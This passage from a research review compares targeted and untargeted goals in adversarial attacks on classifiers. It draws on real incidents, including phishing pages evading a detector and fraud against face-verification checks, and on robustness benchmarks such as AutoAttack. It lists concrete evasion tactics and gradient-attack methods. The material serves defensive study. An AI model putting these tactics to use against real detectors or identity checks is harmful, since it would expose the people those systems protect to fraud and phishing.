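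*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) examines the same database more closely, checking each attack for its goal, the attacker's knowledge and its specificity. It identifies 12 real attacks that were missing from MITRE ATLAS, the US research organisation MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. But the database entries often lack the detail needed for these checks. For example, one entry covers Tek Fog, an app that political operatives in India allegedly used to push topics up the trending lists and take over inactive WhatsApp accounts. It has no information about what the operatives knew of the systems they were manipulating. The case is also weak evidence because The Wire, the news site that published the allegations, later withdrew its reports.

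Records of real attacks may improve. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) discusses how to annotate AI incidents in a standard form and includes the attacker's goal as one dimension for classifying attacks.

Because the database held so little, Apruzzese and colleagues turned to a security company's detector of phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. The detector combines several image classifiers, including one that identifies logos. It blocks or allows pages automatically and passes those it can't score with confidence to human analysts. In July 2022, it processed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain.

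Two of the authors inspected the uncertain pages until they had found 100 that could be adversarial examples, which took about 4,600 pages. The pages they discarded were merely unlike the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo. The 100 they kept used simple tricks, often several at once:

| Tactic | Pages (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Changing the style of the company's name | 25 |
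| Blurring the logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| Leaving out the company's name | 16 |
| Leaving out the logo | 13 |
| Using a different logo | 12 |
| Stretching the logo | 11 |
| Overlaying or repeating forms and images | 10 |
| Adding background patterns | 8 |
| Disguising the words "log in" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The authors think it unlikely that the phishers computed any of these changes from a model's gradients, although they concede that a page alone can't prove how somebody made it. The phishers' goal is easier to establish. A phishing page is useless if the detector blocks it, so all 100 pages needed the same output, "benign". Because the detector has only two possible outputs, this goal is both targeted and untargeted. The study is therefore good evidence that real attackers use low-effort methods, but it does not show that they seek a different kind of error from the one researchers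 measure.

The logo classifier inside a phishing detector has many possible answers, and a phisher imitating a bank doesn't need a particular one. Any answer that stops the detector from connecting the page with the bank will probably do, unless it is another company whose customers the detector also protects. Blurring, cropping and stretching the logo suit this purpose because they make the right answer less likely without steering the classifier towards a chosen wrong one. So an attacker with a fixed goal for the whole system can have a nearly untargeted goal for one of its parts. A test that counted any error by the logo classifier would be a fair approximation of this threat.

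Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers of defence against spammers on Facebook, which look for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, suspicious activity and forbidden content. A post must get past all four, and a spammer whose post disappears usually can't tell which layer caught it. Since a single post earns very little, spammers have to publish in bulk. They don't care which posts get through, but they need the specific output "allow" for a post to succeed.

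A real attacker may also need more than a wrong label. In a 2021 contest analysed in the paper, teams had to alter ten phishing pages so that each would get past seven detectors. An attempt counted only if the detector put the probability of phishing below 0.1. Four teams succeeded on all 70 combinations of page and detector, using between 320 and 9,982 queries. A phishing page rated at 0.4 would count as a detector error in an ordinary test with a cut-off of 0.5, but it would not have counted as a success in the contest. A system like the commercial detector might also have sent it to an analyst.

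### Impersonation, dodging and disruption

The difference between targeted and untargeted goals is clearer in identity checks, because a system can mistake a face for many other faces. MITRE ATLAS describes a man who filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California in 2020 and 2021 and received at least $3.4 million. ID.me verified applicants by comparing the photograph on an identity document with a selfie. The man obtained fake driving licences with stolen personal details and pictures of himself in wigs, then wore the matching wig for each selfie.

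The attack was targeted because he needed the system to accept him as a particular person. The face comparison was correct, since both pictures showed the same man, and the error was trusting the licence. Among the 88 papers they surveyed, Apruzzese and colleagues also found laboratory attacks that succeeded although the model had labelled its input correctly. Robust accuracy can't be used to detect such attacks, whether the test assumes a targeted or an untargeted goal.

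In another case in ATLAS, two people in China got past the face check of a local tax system. They turned photographs of other people into videos and sent these to the system in place of the phone's live camera feed. The resulting invoice fraud brought in $77 million, according to ATLAS. Here too, the attackers impersonated chosen people and did not need the faint pixel changes that laboratory tests usually allow.

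Other people only want to go unrecognised. During the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, many demonstrators covered their faces, partly for fear of face recognition. Their goal was untargeted, because a wrong match would have served them as well as no match. They had this goal whether or not the police were running face recognition on the cameras.

Other attacks aim to make a system unavailable. In 2023, activists in San Francisco disabled driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, which made the cars stop until somebody removed the cone. The activists wanted this specific reaction in order to take the service off the road. In November of the same year, OpenAI attributed outages of ChatGPT to traffic that resembled a denial-of-service attack. Such an attack overwhelms a service with requests and does not require the model to produce a wrong output.

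The attack on Microsoft's chatbot Tay falls between targeted and untargeted, because users wanted it to post offensive messages but no particular one. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) recount in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* that Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter, and that users taught it to post abuse within 24 hours of its release. Microsoft then took the bot offline, so the integrity violation led to a loss of availability.

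| Incident | Property violated | Inputs or victims | Output the attackers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages, 2022 | Integrity | Indiscriminate: any page that gets through | Targeted: "benign", the only wrong decision |
| Unemployment claims with wigs | Integrity | Sample-specific: the man's own face and stolen identities | Targeted: acceptance as the chosen person |
| Videos fed to a tax system's face check | Integrity | Sample-specific: selected victims | Targeted: acceptance as the chosen person |
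| Demonstrators covering their faces | Integrity | Sample-specific: their own faces | Untargeted: no match or anyone else |
| Cones on driverless taxis | Availability | Indiscriminate: any such taxi | Targeted: stopping |
| Suspected flood of requests to ChatGPT | Availability | Indiscriminate: all users | None |
| Abuse taught to Tay | Integrity, then availability | Indiscriminate: any reader | In between: any offensive message |

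These incidents are not a representative sample, so the number of rows of each kind doesn't show how common that kind of attack is. They do show that some real attackers don't want a specific wrong output. In every case where the attackers were after money, however, they wanted a specific output. This is expected, because a fraudster gets paid for an approval, not for just any error.

### What practitioners have been asked

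Surveys of people who build or protect AI systems have mostly asked about things other than attackers' goals. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 practitioners to find out whether the attacks in research papers would be possible in practice. They asked who could access the training data, the model and its outputs. All six types of attack they considered were relevant, but papers often assumed that attackers had access to a larger share of the training data, or could make more queries, than companies usually allow.

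Grosse and colleagues sort the six types of attack by goal, assigning poisoning to availability, backdoors and evasion to integrity, and three ways of stealing information to confidentiality. This classification comes from the research literature, not from the respondents. It also assumes that a backdoor triggers "a specified classification output", while evasion only has to get an altered sample misclassified. A practitioner who calls evasion relevant under this definition could therefore be worried about one particular error or about any error.

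The survey by Kakkad and colleagues is more recent but has only 12 participants from industry, so one person's answer shifts a result by about eight percentage points. Its hypotheses concern the participants' training, their employers' security policies and what leads companies to adopt protective measures, but none concerns what attackers want. Participants with a background in security were more concerned about attacks. In summarizing the standard taxonomy, Kakkad and colleagues also describe integrity attacks as aiming at false positives, whereas Barreno and colleagues linked them to false negatives. Survey answers about "integrity" would be hard to compare while its definition remains this unsettled.

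Shapira and colleagues came closer to asking about goals when they tried out their risk assessment on six working systems. The developers of each system rated how much harm different attacks would do, with separate questions about wrong outputs for chosen inputs, wrong outputs for all inputs and excessive use of computing power. Integrity was the most critical concern overall. Availability ranked high where a system had to respond in real time, such as one that steers satellite beams. But the integrity questions distinguished attacks by the inputs affected, and developers were not asked whether one wrong output would be worse than another, so a carmaker could not have recorded that it feared the output "speed limit" more than "give way".

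### Which attacks leave a record

Records of real attacks are also skewed toward attacks that people notice. Every user sees when a service stops, but a successful impersonation looks like an ordinary login by the right person. Shapira and colleagues studied six systems, including one that ranks product reviews. Its developers considered availability attacks less serious because users or administrators would notice them and fix the problem quickly.

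Differences in detection rates can greatly distort a count of attacks. Suppose attackers carry out 100 impersonations and cause 100 outages, and the victims detect 10% of the impersonations and 90% of the outages. An incident database that recorded every detected case would contain nine outages for each impersonation, even though the two were equally common. Nobody can correct the existing records for this because the true detection rates are unknown.

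Fraud is more likely to be recorded than an outage because it leaves a victim with a loss, which can lead to an investigation and a trial. The unemployment claims became a documented case because somebody eventually traced the payments. An outage may be over within hours, and the company may attribute it to a technical fault or log it as an ordinary network attack unrelated to AI.

Dodging probably leaves the fewest traces. An impersonator creates a false entry under someone's name, which that person may discover. When a face recognition system fails to recognise somebody, there is often no entry and nobody with a reason to complain. The small number of documented dodging cases is therefore poor evidence that few people attempt it, and the same records can't support the claim that real attackers nearly always want to be recognised as a specific person.

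The phishing study has a similar gap, because the analysts could examine only pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. Pages that the detector confidently classified as harmless would never have reached them, so the most successful evasions are missing from the 100. Those pages would have had the same goal, since a phisher always needs the detector to output "benign", but they may have used methods other than blurred logos and missing names.

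## Image-classifier benchmarks with full access to the model

The complaint that research measured "any error" is mostly about white-box tests of image classifiers. Researchers have used these tests for over a decade to compare defences on public image datasets, mainly MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The results below show how the standard tests came to count errors and why ImageNet was an exception for a few years. Most of them date from 2018 to 2020, so they don't show how robust current models are.

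### Two ways to search for an error

A classifier converts its scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss on a label k is

L(x, k) = −log p(k),

where p(k) is the probability the model gives that label. The loss is near zero when the model is almost certain of the label, and it grows as the probability falls. An untargeted attack usually raises the loss on the correct label y, and a targeted attack lowers the loss on the chosen label t:

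untargeted: maximise L(x′, y)

targeted: minimise L(x′, t)

PGD, the step-by-step search described earlier, works for either goal, with only the label and the sign of the step changed. At each step, it computes the gradient, which gives the direction to move each pixel to raise the loss. An untargeted attacker moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss on y, while a targeted attacker moves them slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on t.

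Suppose a model assigns a photograph of a German shepherd probabilities of 0.70 for "German shepherd", 0.25 for "Doberman" and 0.05 for "teapot". The loss is 0.36 on the correct label and 3.00 on "teapot". An untargeted attack might change the probabilities to 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05. This raises the loss on the correct label to 0.92 and makes "Doberman" the top prediction, so the attack succeeds. The loss on "teapot" is still 3.00, so an attacker who wanted that label is no closer to getting it.

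A higher loss doesn't always mean an error. If the correct label has a probability of 0.40 and the other two have 0.30 each, the loss is also 0.92, but the model's answer is still right. Many attacks therefore use the gap between two labels' scores, defined earlier, instead of the loss. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* that attacks using the gap reduced accuracy more than attacks using the loss.

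### The goals of the early attacks

The best-known early attacks did not share a goal.

| Attack | What the search looks for | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | The smallest change that produces a chosen label | Targeted, on the likelier reading |
| Fast gradient sign method | One step that raises the loss on the correct label | Untargeted in its usual form |
| DeepFool | The smallest change that reaches the edge of the correct class | Untargeted |
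| Carlini and Wagner | The smallest change that produces a chosen label | Targeted |
| PGD, as Aleksander Madry and colleagues used it | Many steps that raise the loss on the correct label | Untargeted |

Readers can't tell from an attack's name which goal a researcher used it for. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) ran the fast gradient sign method and Carlini and Wagner's attack with both targeted and untargeted goals. DeepFool was the only attack they used for a single goal.

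Madry's work had the most influence on later tests because it used the attack for training as well. In adversarial training, the training program attacks each picture and then adjusts the model to classify the altered picture correctly. The aim is to find the weights that minimise

average over the pictures of max L(x′, y),

where the maximum covers every alteration within the budget. The inner search raises the loss on the correct label and doesn't favour any wrong one, so this kind of training prepares a model for untargeted attacks. It was also one of the few defences of its time that held up when other researchers attacked it, and later defences usually took it as their starting point.

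### Why ImageNet tests used random targets

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, testers generally counted any error as a successful attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used untargeted attacks on these datasets but gave each ImageNet picture a random target label, because some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes look so similar that confusing them, such as mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman, may not be a meaningful error. Their attacks broke six of nine recent defences completely and one partially.

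This was advice for people who want to show that an attack works. Athalye and colleagues added that the opposite applies to defenders, because robustness to untargeted attacks is harder to show. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) adopted only the advice for attackers, citing the dog-breed argument as their reason for testing an ImageNet defence solely against targeted attacks. They also used only targeted attacks in training. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) followed the same protocol in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* and called it common.

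These two papers reported the model's accuracy under attack, which falls whenever the label is wrong, so the dog-breed argument doesn't fit their score. If an attack aimed at "teapot" only changes the label to "Doberman", the picture still counts as an error, although random targets were meant to exclude this kind of confusion. Reporting the share of pictures that were given their target label would have excluded it. Athalye and colleagues reported both that share and the accuracy.

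Random targets made the attacker's task harder. A search for "teapot" may use up its budget without changing the model's answer, even if "Doberman" would have been easy to produce. The model then keeps its correct label and looks robust. A tester who considers confusion between breeds trivial could have kept the untargeted attack and counted any dog label as correct. That would have excluded the trivial errors without requiring the attacker to produce an unrelated label.

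Kannan and colleagues also reported how often the correct label was among the model's five highest-scoring ones. This measure allows for some confusion between similar breeds, and it raised their defence's reported accuracy from 27.9% to 55.4%. But the attacks weren't designed to push the correct label out of the top five, so the higher figure doesn't show how accurate the model would be against attacks that were.

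### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan and colleagues proposed a defence called adversarial logit pairing, or ALP. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. During training, ALP adds a penalty that grows with the difference between the logits for a picture and those for an altered version of it. The aim was for the model to give both versions nearly the same logits, as well as the same label.

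Kannan and colleagues reported that adversarial logit pairing reached 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under white-box targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255. The best earlier defence reached 1.5%, and their own adversarial training without logit pairing reached 3.9%. They tried eight attacks, which aimed at either a random label or the label with the lowest predicted probability, and reported the lowest accuracy. None of the attacks took more than ten steps.

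In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested a model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Accuracy fell considerably when they raised the number of steps in the released test program from 20 to 100. They then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it for up to 1,000 steps.

| Test at 16/255 | Attacker's goal | Most steps | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
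|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kannan and colleagues | Random or least likely label | 10 | 27.9% | Not reported |
| Engstrom and colleagues | Random label | 1,000 | 0.6% | 98.6% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | Any wrong label | 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Under the longer targeted attack, the model gave 98.6% of the pictures the label the attacker had chosen and another 0.8% a different wrong label. Switching to an untargeted attack then lowered accuracy only from 0.6% to 0.1%. Nearly all of the fall from 27.9% occurred while the attack was still targeted, so the longer search, rather than the change of goal, refuted the claim. ALP is therefore a poor example of a weakness to untargeted attacks that targeted attacks failed to reveal.

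Engstrom and colleagues also plotted how the loss changes around individual images. The ALP model's loss surface was sometimes bumpier than an undefended model's, so the attack, which follows the slope, needed more steps, but it still succeeded. With perturbations of up to 16/255, both models' accuracy was roughly zero.

Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released model. In private correspondence, they said that the figures in their paper came from other models, which they had not released and were still investigating. Their paper does describe an Inception-v3 model trained on ImageNet, whereas Engstrom and colleagues attacked a residual network. The re-test therefore shows that the released model is not robust, but leaves the original 27.9% unconfirmed. Kurakin and Goodfellow later co-wrote evaluation advice with Carlini and colleagues, which recommends that researchers release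 the model they tested, because results for any other model may not be comparable.

A second re-test makes it less likely that Engstrom and colleagues had picked an unrepresentative model. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that the first re-test covered one model, trained with ALP on clean pictures, although Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining ALP with adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues examined another released model, fine-tuned for a reduced version of ImageNet, and trained several more themselves. All the attacks in the following table had random targets and a budget of 16/255. The longer searches also used larger steps.

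| Training method | 10 steps, 1 start | 400 steps, 1 start | 400 steps, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model with ALP | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Half adversarial training | 25.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| Half adversarial training with ALP | 26.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% |
| Full adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| Full adversarial training with ALP | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

The released model has the highest accuracy in the short test and the lowest in the long one, although the attacker's goal was the same in both. When half of the training pictures were adversarial, ALP still raised accuracy under the strongest attack by about four percentage points. With full adversarial training, it added only 0.2 points, and accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by 4.2 points.

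These cases explain much of the advice that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019. They tell testers to double the number of steps and check that the success rate no longer rises. For a perturbation limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, they expect a white-box attack to need up to 100 or 1,000 steps, far more than the ten that Kannan and colleagues used. They add that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so a low limit on steps rarely represents a real threat. They also ask testers to state whether each attack was targeted or untargeted, and critics to attack a defence only under the conditions covered by its robustness claim. Engstrom and colleagues had already followed the rule for critics before it was written down. They based their verdict on the targeted result and reported the untargeted one as an extra.

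The attacker's goal also matters during training. Engstrom and colleagues criticised ALP for training on targeted attacks, because a search for one particular wrong label may miss the most damaging alteration. Mosbach and colleagues tested this and found that training on untargeted attacks gave higher accuracy under attack.

### Feature denoising

Feature denoising is better for measuring the effect of the attacker's goal, because the original test used a long search. Xie and colleagues noticed that slightly altering a picture causes large, noisy changes in a network's intermediate calculations, called features. They added layers that smooth the features and combined these layers with adversarial training.

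With random targets and a budget of 16/255, their network was 55.7% accurate after ten attack steps, 45.5% after 100 and 42.6% after 2,000. The same network without the extra layers fell from 52.5% after ten steps to 39.2% after 2,000. Both networks lost little accuracy between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, so a longer search of the same kind would probably have changed these results little.

Qin and colleagues retested the published networks at the same budget with an untargeted attack. Accuracy was 7.5% for the network with denoising, down from 42.6% under the targeted attack, and 6.3% for the one without. ALP's accuracy was half a point lower under an untargeted attack than under a targeted one.

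The comparison is imperfect because Xie and colleagues used all 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set, while Qin and colleagues used 1,000 and optimized the gap between the model's scores. But chance variation in a sample of 1,000 pictures is only a few percentage points, and the original search had nearly levelled off, so these differences probably don't explain the 35-point fall. Xie and colleagues had also trained both networks on targeted attacks, which may have left them less prepared for untargeted ones.

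The re-test by Qin and colleagues is even more useful because it measured both targeted and untargeted attacks on the same pictures, at two limits on how much each picture could be changed. It included their own defence, which trains a network so that its loss is almost linear near each picture. For the smaller limit, they trained all three networks themselves.

| Budget | Defence | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under untargeted attack | Success rate for random targets |
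|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Adversarial training | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| 4/255 | Feature denoising | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |
| 4/255 | Local linearity | 72.7% | 47.0% | 0.4% |
| 16/255 | Adversarial training | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| 16/255 | Feature denoising | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
| 16/255 | Local linearity | 51.2% | 6.1% | 43.8% |

Which goal gives the more informative test depends on the budget. At 4/255, the three defences look equally good and nearly perfect against random targets, but under untargeted attacks all of them fail on more than half of the pictures, and one is clearly better than the others. At 16/255, the untargeted scores are all close to zero, while the success rates for random targets still differ by up to six points.

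The earlier formula for random targets, u × m / (K − 1), gives a rough estimate from these figures of m, the average number of wrong labels within reach of each vulnerable picture. For feature denoising at 16/255, the untargeted rate u is 92.5% and the random-target rate is 38%, so m is about 410. At 4/255, u is 61.1% and the random-target rate is 0.4%, so m is about 7. The second estimate depends on only about four successes, and both assume that the searches succeed whenever success is possible. Even so, the estimates suggest that raising the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 typically increases an attacker's choice of wrong labels from a handful to hundreds.

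Gowal and colleagues, who compared the same two networks, suggested that denoising reduces the number of labels an attacker can make a network output. The figures at 16/255 support this idea only weakly, since the difference between success rates of 38% and 40% on 1,000 pictures could be due to chance.

Qin and colleagues doubted whether 16/255 was a sensible budget, because people could see the changes and the altered pictures seemed to contain parts of objects from other classes. A label counted as wrong in such a test may partly describe what is now in the picture. This doubt also applies to the ALP results, which used the same budget.

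### AutoAttack

By 2020, so many defences had failed under better attacks that published scores were hard to trust. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein responded with AutoAttack, which they introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It is a fixed set of attacks that needs no adjustment for each new defence.

One problem they wanted to solve was that a model can defeat the ordinary untargeted search simply by being very confident. If z(k) is the score for label k, the gradient of the loss on the correct label is

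−(1 − p(y)) ∇z(y) + Σ p(k) ∇z(k),

where the sum runs over the wrong labels. When p(y) is almost 1, every term is almost zero, and the computer may round the whole gradient to zero. The search then has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 1,000 has this effect without changing a single answer, so it would make the model look more robust than it is.

A targeted search is less prone to this problem. Applying the same formula to the target label t while the model is still certain of the correct label y gives a gradient close to ∇z(y) − ∇z(t), which is large enough to follow. Moving against it lowers the correct label's score and raises the target's.

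Croce and Hein's own solution was to divide the gap between two scores by a measure of how far apart the model's top scores are. For a target t, the search maximises

−(z(y) − z(t)) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2),

where z₁, z₃ and z₄ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves this ratio unchanged. On one CIFAR-10 model, the ordinary loss left an accuracy of 79.67%, while targeted searches with the ratio reduced it to 41.16%. Both figures count any error, so the difference lies entirely in how well the two methods searched.

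AutoAttack combines four methods:

| Method | What each search aims for | Searches per picture |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with automatic step size, ordinary loss | Any error | 1 |
| PGD with automatic step size, score ratio | One chosen wrong label | 9 |
| FAB, which looks for the smallest sufficient change | One chosen wrong label | 9 |
| Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses no gradient | Any error | 1 |

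The automatic version of PGD starts with large steps and halves them when fewer than three-quarters of recent steps have improved the objective, or when the best result has stopped improving. After each halving, it continues from the best point so far. The nine target labels are the wrong labels with the highest scores on the unaltered picture. These are all the wrong labels in CIFAR-10, but only nine of the 999 in ImageNet.

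AutoAttack counts a picture as broken if any of its methods produces any wrong label. Its result is therefore an untargeted score, although 18 of its 20 searches target a specific label. It doesn't measure how often an attacker gets a chosen label, though a reader could easily think so after seeing "targeted" in its description.

Croce and Hein used targeted searches for two reasons. The untargeted version of FAB computes a separate gradient for every class at each step, which takes too much time and memory with 100 or 1,000 classes. Targeted searches also found more errors. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version of PGD gave a lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 comparisons, and the targeted version of FAB did so in 29 of 32. The largest difference was 12.48 percentage points.

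Part of this advantage may come from extra computation, because the untargeted versions had five random starts and the targeted versions had nine targets. On MNIST, the untargeted versions usually did better, but Croce and Hein kept the targeted ones because Square Attack was stronger than both the untargeted and targeted versions on that dataset.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models with no random component, taken from recent papers on defences. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The exception was the CIFAR-10 model of Qin and colleagues, whose robust accuracy was 52.84% under AutoAttack and 52.81% in the original paper. Qin and colleagues had already targeted every wrong label in turn, with many more restarts than AutoAttack.

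Their results also show that a weak search can rank models incorrectly. Under an untargeted search, a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary adversarial training scored 55.26% accuracy, slightly ahead of their own method at 54.95%. When they targeted each wrong label in turn, ordinary adversarial training fell to 49.79% and their method to 52.81%. Both tests counted any misclassification as a success for the attacker, so they differed only in the search.

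### Public rankings and benchmarks

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, turned this kind of test into a public ranking of defences. Its main tables rank models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, so they count any error. It also ranks models on common image corruptions, such as noise and blur, which involve no attacker and therefore no target.

In 2020, Croce and Hein measured robust accuracies of up to 59.53% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The only ImageNet model they tested with a limit on each pixel had a robust accuracy of 27.6% at 4/255.

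Dong and colleagues measured both targeted and untargeted attacks. They tested eight defences on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet, using 15 attack methods, and chose a random target for each image in the targeted attacks. They plotted the results as curves over a range of budgets, as Biggio and Roli also recommend. One form of adversarial training did better than another when the attacker could make only small changes, but worse when the attacker could make larger ones.

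On ImageNet, feature denoising had the highest accuracy of the eight defences under untargeted white-box attacks. Its original score, measured with random-target attacks, had greatly overstated its robustness to untargeted ones, but it still outperformed ALP, as it had in the random-target results.

The two success rates in this benchmark have different denominators, so one can't simply be subtracted from the other. Dong and colleagues divided untargeted successes by the number of pictures the model had classified correctly before the attack, and targeted successes by the number of all pictures. The ALP model they tested classified about 49% of unaltered pictures correctly. In the extreme case where an attacker obtained the target label on all of those pictures and on none of the others, the untargeted success rate would be 100% and the targeted rate about 49%, even though the attacker had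 achieved both goals on the same pictures.

Dong and colleagues measured both targeted and untargeted attacks, but they put the untargeted accuracy curves in the main part of their paper and most of the targeted results in an appendix. Readers who wanted one number for each defence would have found the untargeted one first.

A newer benchmark, AttackBench, ranks attacks instead of defences. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 102 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Every attack has the same computing allowance, and any misclassification within the perturbation budget counts as a success. For each model, AttackBench combines the best results of all the attacks into one curve and scores each attack by how close it comes to that curve. A score of 100% means that no other attack did better at any perturbation budget.

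The best-performing attacks were σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD, the automatic version of PGD from AutoAttack. Cinà and colleagues found that the choice of software library could matter as much as the choice of attack. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. A company that tested its model with the lower-scoring version could greatly overestimate the model's robustness, whether the attack was targeted or untargeted.

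Because AttackBench counts any misclassification as a success, it doesn't show which attack is best at producing a chosen label. An attack that quickly reaches the nearest wrong label can rank high and still be poor at reaching a distant one. Someone testing for a specific error can use the ranking to shortlist attacks, but would then have to compare them again with that error as the target.

### Why most benchmarks count any error

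One good reason for benchmark designers to use untargeted scoring is that true robust accuracy is a lower bound on robustness to attacks aimed at any particular target, as explained earlier. A targeted score doesn't provide such a bound for errors that the tester didn't think of.

Untargeted scoring also avoids the choice of a target, which made a large difference in Carlini and Wagner's results. Scores from papers that choose targets differently can't be compared. Untargeted scoring gives each model one number for a given dataset and budget, so the models can be ranked.

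Some research doesn't assume a particular attacker. Carlini and colleagues list three motives for studying robustness: defending against real attackers, finding out how a system behaves in the worst case, and measuring how far machines still are from human perception. Any model that mistakes a slightly altered image of a dog for a teapot or a cat is relevant to the third motive, because a person wouldn't make either mistake. For the first motive, they want the test to represent a realistic attacker, and they note that few people would profit from making a self-driving car misread signs.

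The main objection is that an untargeted score counts harmless and dangerous errors equally. The dog-breed argument was an early form of this objection, and the results of Qin and colleagues give it some support. At 4/255, an attacker could cause errors on about 60% of the pictures but could rarely obtain a randomly chosen label. The few labels the attacker could obtain were probably, in many cases, classes similar to the correct one, although Qin and colleagues didn't report which labels these were. At 16/255, the attacker could obtain hundreds of labels, and similarity between classes can't explain most of the errors.

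Random targets don't answer the objection well, because hardly any attacker wants a random label. A table with a separate success rate for every pair of correct and wrong labels would be more useful. It would have 90 entries for CIFAR-10 and 999,000 for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack already aims at all nine wrong labels, so a tester could produce the table by letting every search finish and recording the label it reached. Qin and colleagues did not test every label on ImageNet because doing so could take several days on 50 graphics processors, even for 1,000 pictures.

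A tester could instead measure only the dangerous pairs of true and target classes, but someone has to decide which pairs those are. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet contain images of animals, vehicles and household objects, with no information about how harmful each error would be. The harm from mistaking a truck for a ship depends on what the model controls, and models tested on these benchmarks don't control anything.

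## Experiments in which the attacker cannot see inside the model

Most attackers can't inspect the model they want to fool, so they can't run the white-box searches that produce the benchmark scores. They can still try transfer attacks, in which they make examples using a substitute model and then try them on the hidden one. For years, it was easy to make examples that caused some error in a hidden classifier, but they seldom made it give the label the attacker had chosen.

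### Why errors transfer more easily than labels

Let f be the substitute and g the hidden model. A targeted attacker finds an altered picture x′ that f labels t. If g gives x′ any wrong label, the error has transferred. If g answers t, the label has transferred too. The chance of this is a product of two factors:

P(g(x′) = t) = P(g(x′) ≠ y) × P(g(x′) = t | g(x′) ≠ y).

The targeted success rate on a hidden model is the product of two factors. The first is the share of examples that cause an error. The second, which can be called label agreement, is the share of those errors in which the model outputs the attacker's chosen label. If 80% of the examples cause an error and label agreement is 5%, the targeted success rate is 4%. If a hidden model with 1,000 classes had wrong labels that were random, label agreement would be about 0.1%.

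In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) altered a photograph of an anemone fish in two directions, one along the gradient of a network called VGG-16 and one chosen at random. They recorded the label that each of five ImageNet classifiers gave at every point on the resulting plane. Each classifier gave the correct label only in a central region, and the edges of these regions lay in similar places. A change large enough to make one model mislabel the photograph therefore usually made the others mislabel it too.

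Beyond that edge, the classifiers agreed much less. Far from the original picture, even three networks from the ResNet family gave different labels. Many directions lead out of the correct class on both the substitute and the hidden model, but few lead to the same wrong class on both.

Each classifier gave only 9 to 21 of its 1,000 labels anywhere on the plane. This helps to explain why attacks that take a single step along the gradient rarely produce a chosen label, even on the model used to compute the gradient. Liu and colleagues also found that the gradients of different models were almost at right angles to each other. A small step that strongly affects one model may therefore have little effect on another, and very small changes did transfer poorly.

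### Transfer between ImageNet classifiers

For their main experiment, Liu and colleagues used 100 pictures that all five classifiers labelled correctly. For each picture, they chose by hand a target label far in meaning from the correct one. They computed examples on one classifier and tested them on the other four, then repeated the experiment with examples computed on four classifiers at once and tested on the fifth.

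| Hidden classifier | Any error, one substitute | Chosen label, one substitute | Any error, four substitutes | Chosen label, four substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 61–81% | 1–4% | 100% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 62–87% | 1–2% | 99% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 66–83% | 0–3% | 98% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 79–81% | 1–2% | 94% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 82–95% | 1% | 95% | 11% |

When targeted examples were computed on a single substitute classifier, all of them produced the chosen label on that classifier, but at most 4 in 100 did so on any other. Larger changes to the pictures didn't increase that share.

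Attacking four classifiers at once helped a great deal. The search raised the average probability the four gave to the target label, so it favoured pictures where their regions for that label overlap. In one case that Liu and colleagues plotted, the fifth, hidden classifier also had a region for the target label there, though a much smaller one. The target label transferred best to the three ResNets, perhaps because the other two ResNets, close relatives of the hidden one, were always among the four attacked.

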